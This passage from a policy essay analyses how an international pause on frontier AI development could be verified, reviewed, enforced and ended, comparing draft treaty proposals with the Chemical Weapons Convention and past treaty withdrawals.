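The last condition is the one people care about, and it is easy to get wrong. Finke describes an AI system that no tester broke on all ten test cases during 3,000 hours of paid attacks. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people broke it on all ten within five days. An absence of incidents is also poor evidence, because a country that wants the pause to continue could stage an incident, and a pause without incidents doesn't show that development will be safe afterwards.

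Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the countries couldn't agree on them, they could extend the term by two years or end it. This postpones the hardest question until people know more, but a government that wants to resume development can refuse every proposal.

Five years is also too long to wait for the first review. A rule that inspectors must discover any breakout within a year would be strict enough on the first day of Gan's example. By month 12, a follower can catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors could discover a breakout after ten months, meet the standard, and still be too late. The standard would have to get stricter every few months.

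The agreement should also cover how development restarts. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a developer starting a year late could match its original full-speed progress with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. Without a rule, a developer in a hurry would still use half and progress faster than before.

### Who decides, and how to answer a violation

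In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a country can ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council approves, the host has to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another country may search people and vehicles leaving the site. But the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes against it.

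Plan A says less about how countries would settle disputes. In its scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue until they reach a deal. A critic objected that countries won't give a rival the power to destroy their data centers without first agreeing on rules for settling disputes, and doubted that any tie-breaking rule would satisfy both sides. One of the plan's authors at the AI Futures Project replied that better ideas were welcome, and that even this loose arrangement would be better than no deal. The reply is fair but incomplete, because presidents who argue for months could use up most of the response window.

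The punishment for cheating also has to be quick and believable. In Gan's model, the only response to a breakout is to resume development, which is a hard threat to believe if racing is likely to kill everyone. The diplomacy and sanctions in the draft treaty may take longer than a cheater needs to succeed. Destroying compute, as in Plan A, would undo much of the growth that shortens the window.

The critic's objection to this is strong. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but here the alarm might come from experts who often disagree. A country that depended less on AI could also start the destruction deliberately, because its rival would lose more.

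A country may also leave openly. Finke would allow this in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. The clause is mainly there because a country outside the agreement might start to catch up. If no outsider could, Finke would leave the clause out, partly because of how countries have used such clauses before. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries still don't recognize North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors would have to stay until the four months were over. If they left on the day a country gave notice, that country could be ahead before the notice ran out, because after a year's pause a rival with equal compute could catch up in 2.4 months.
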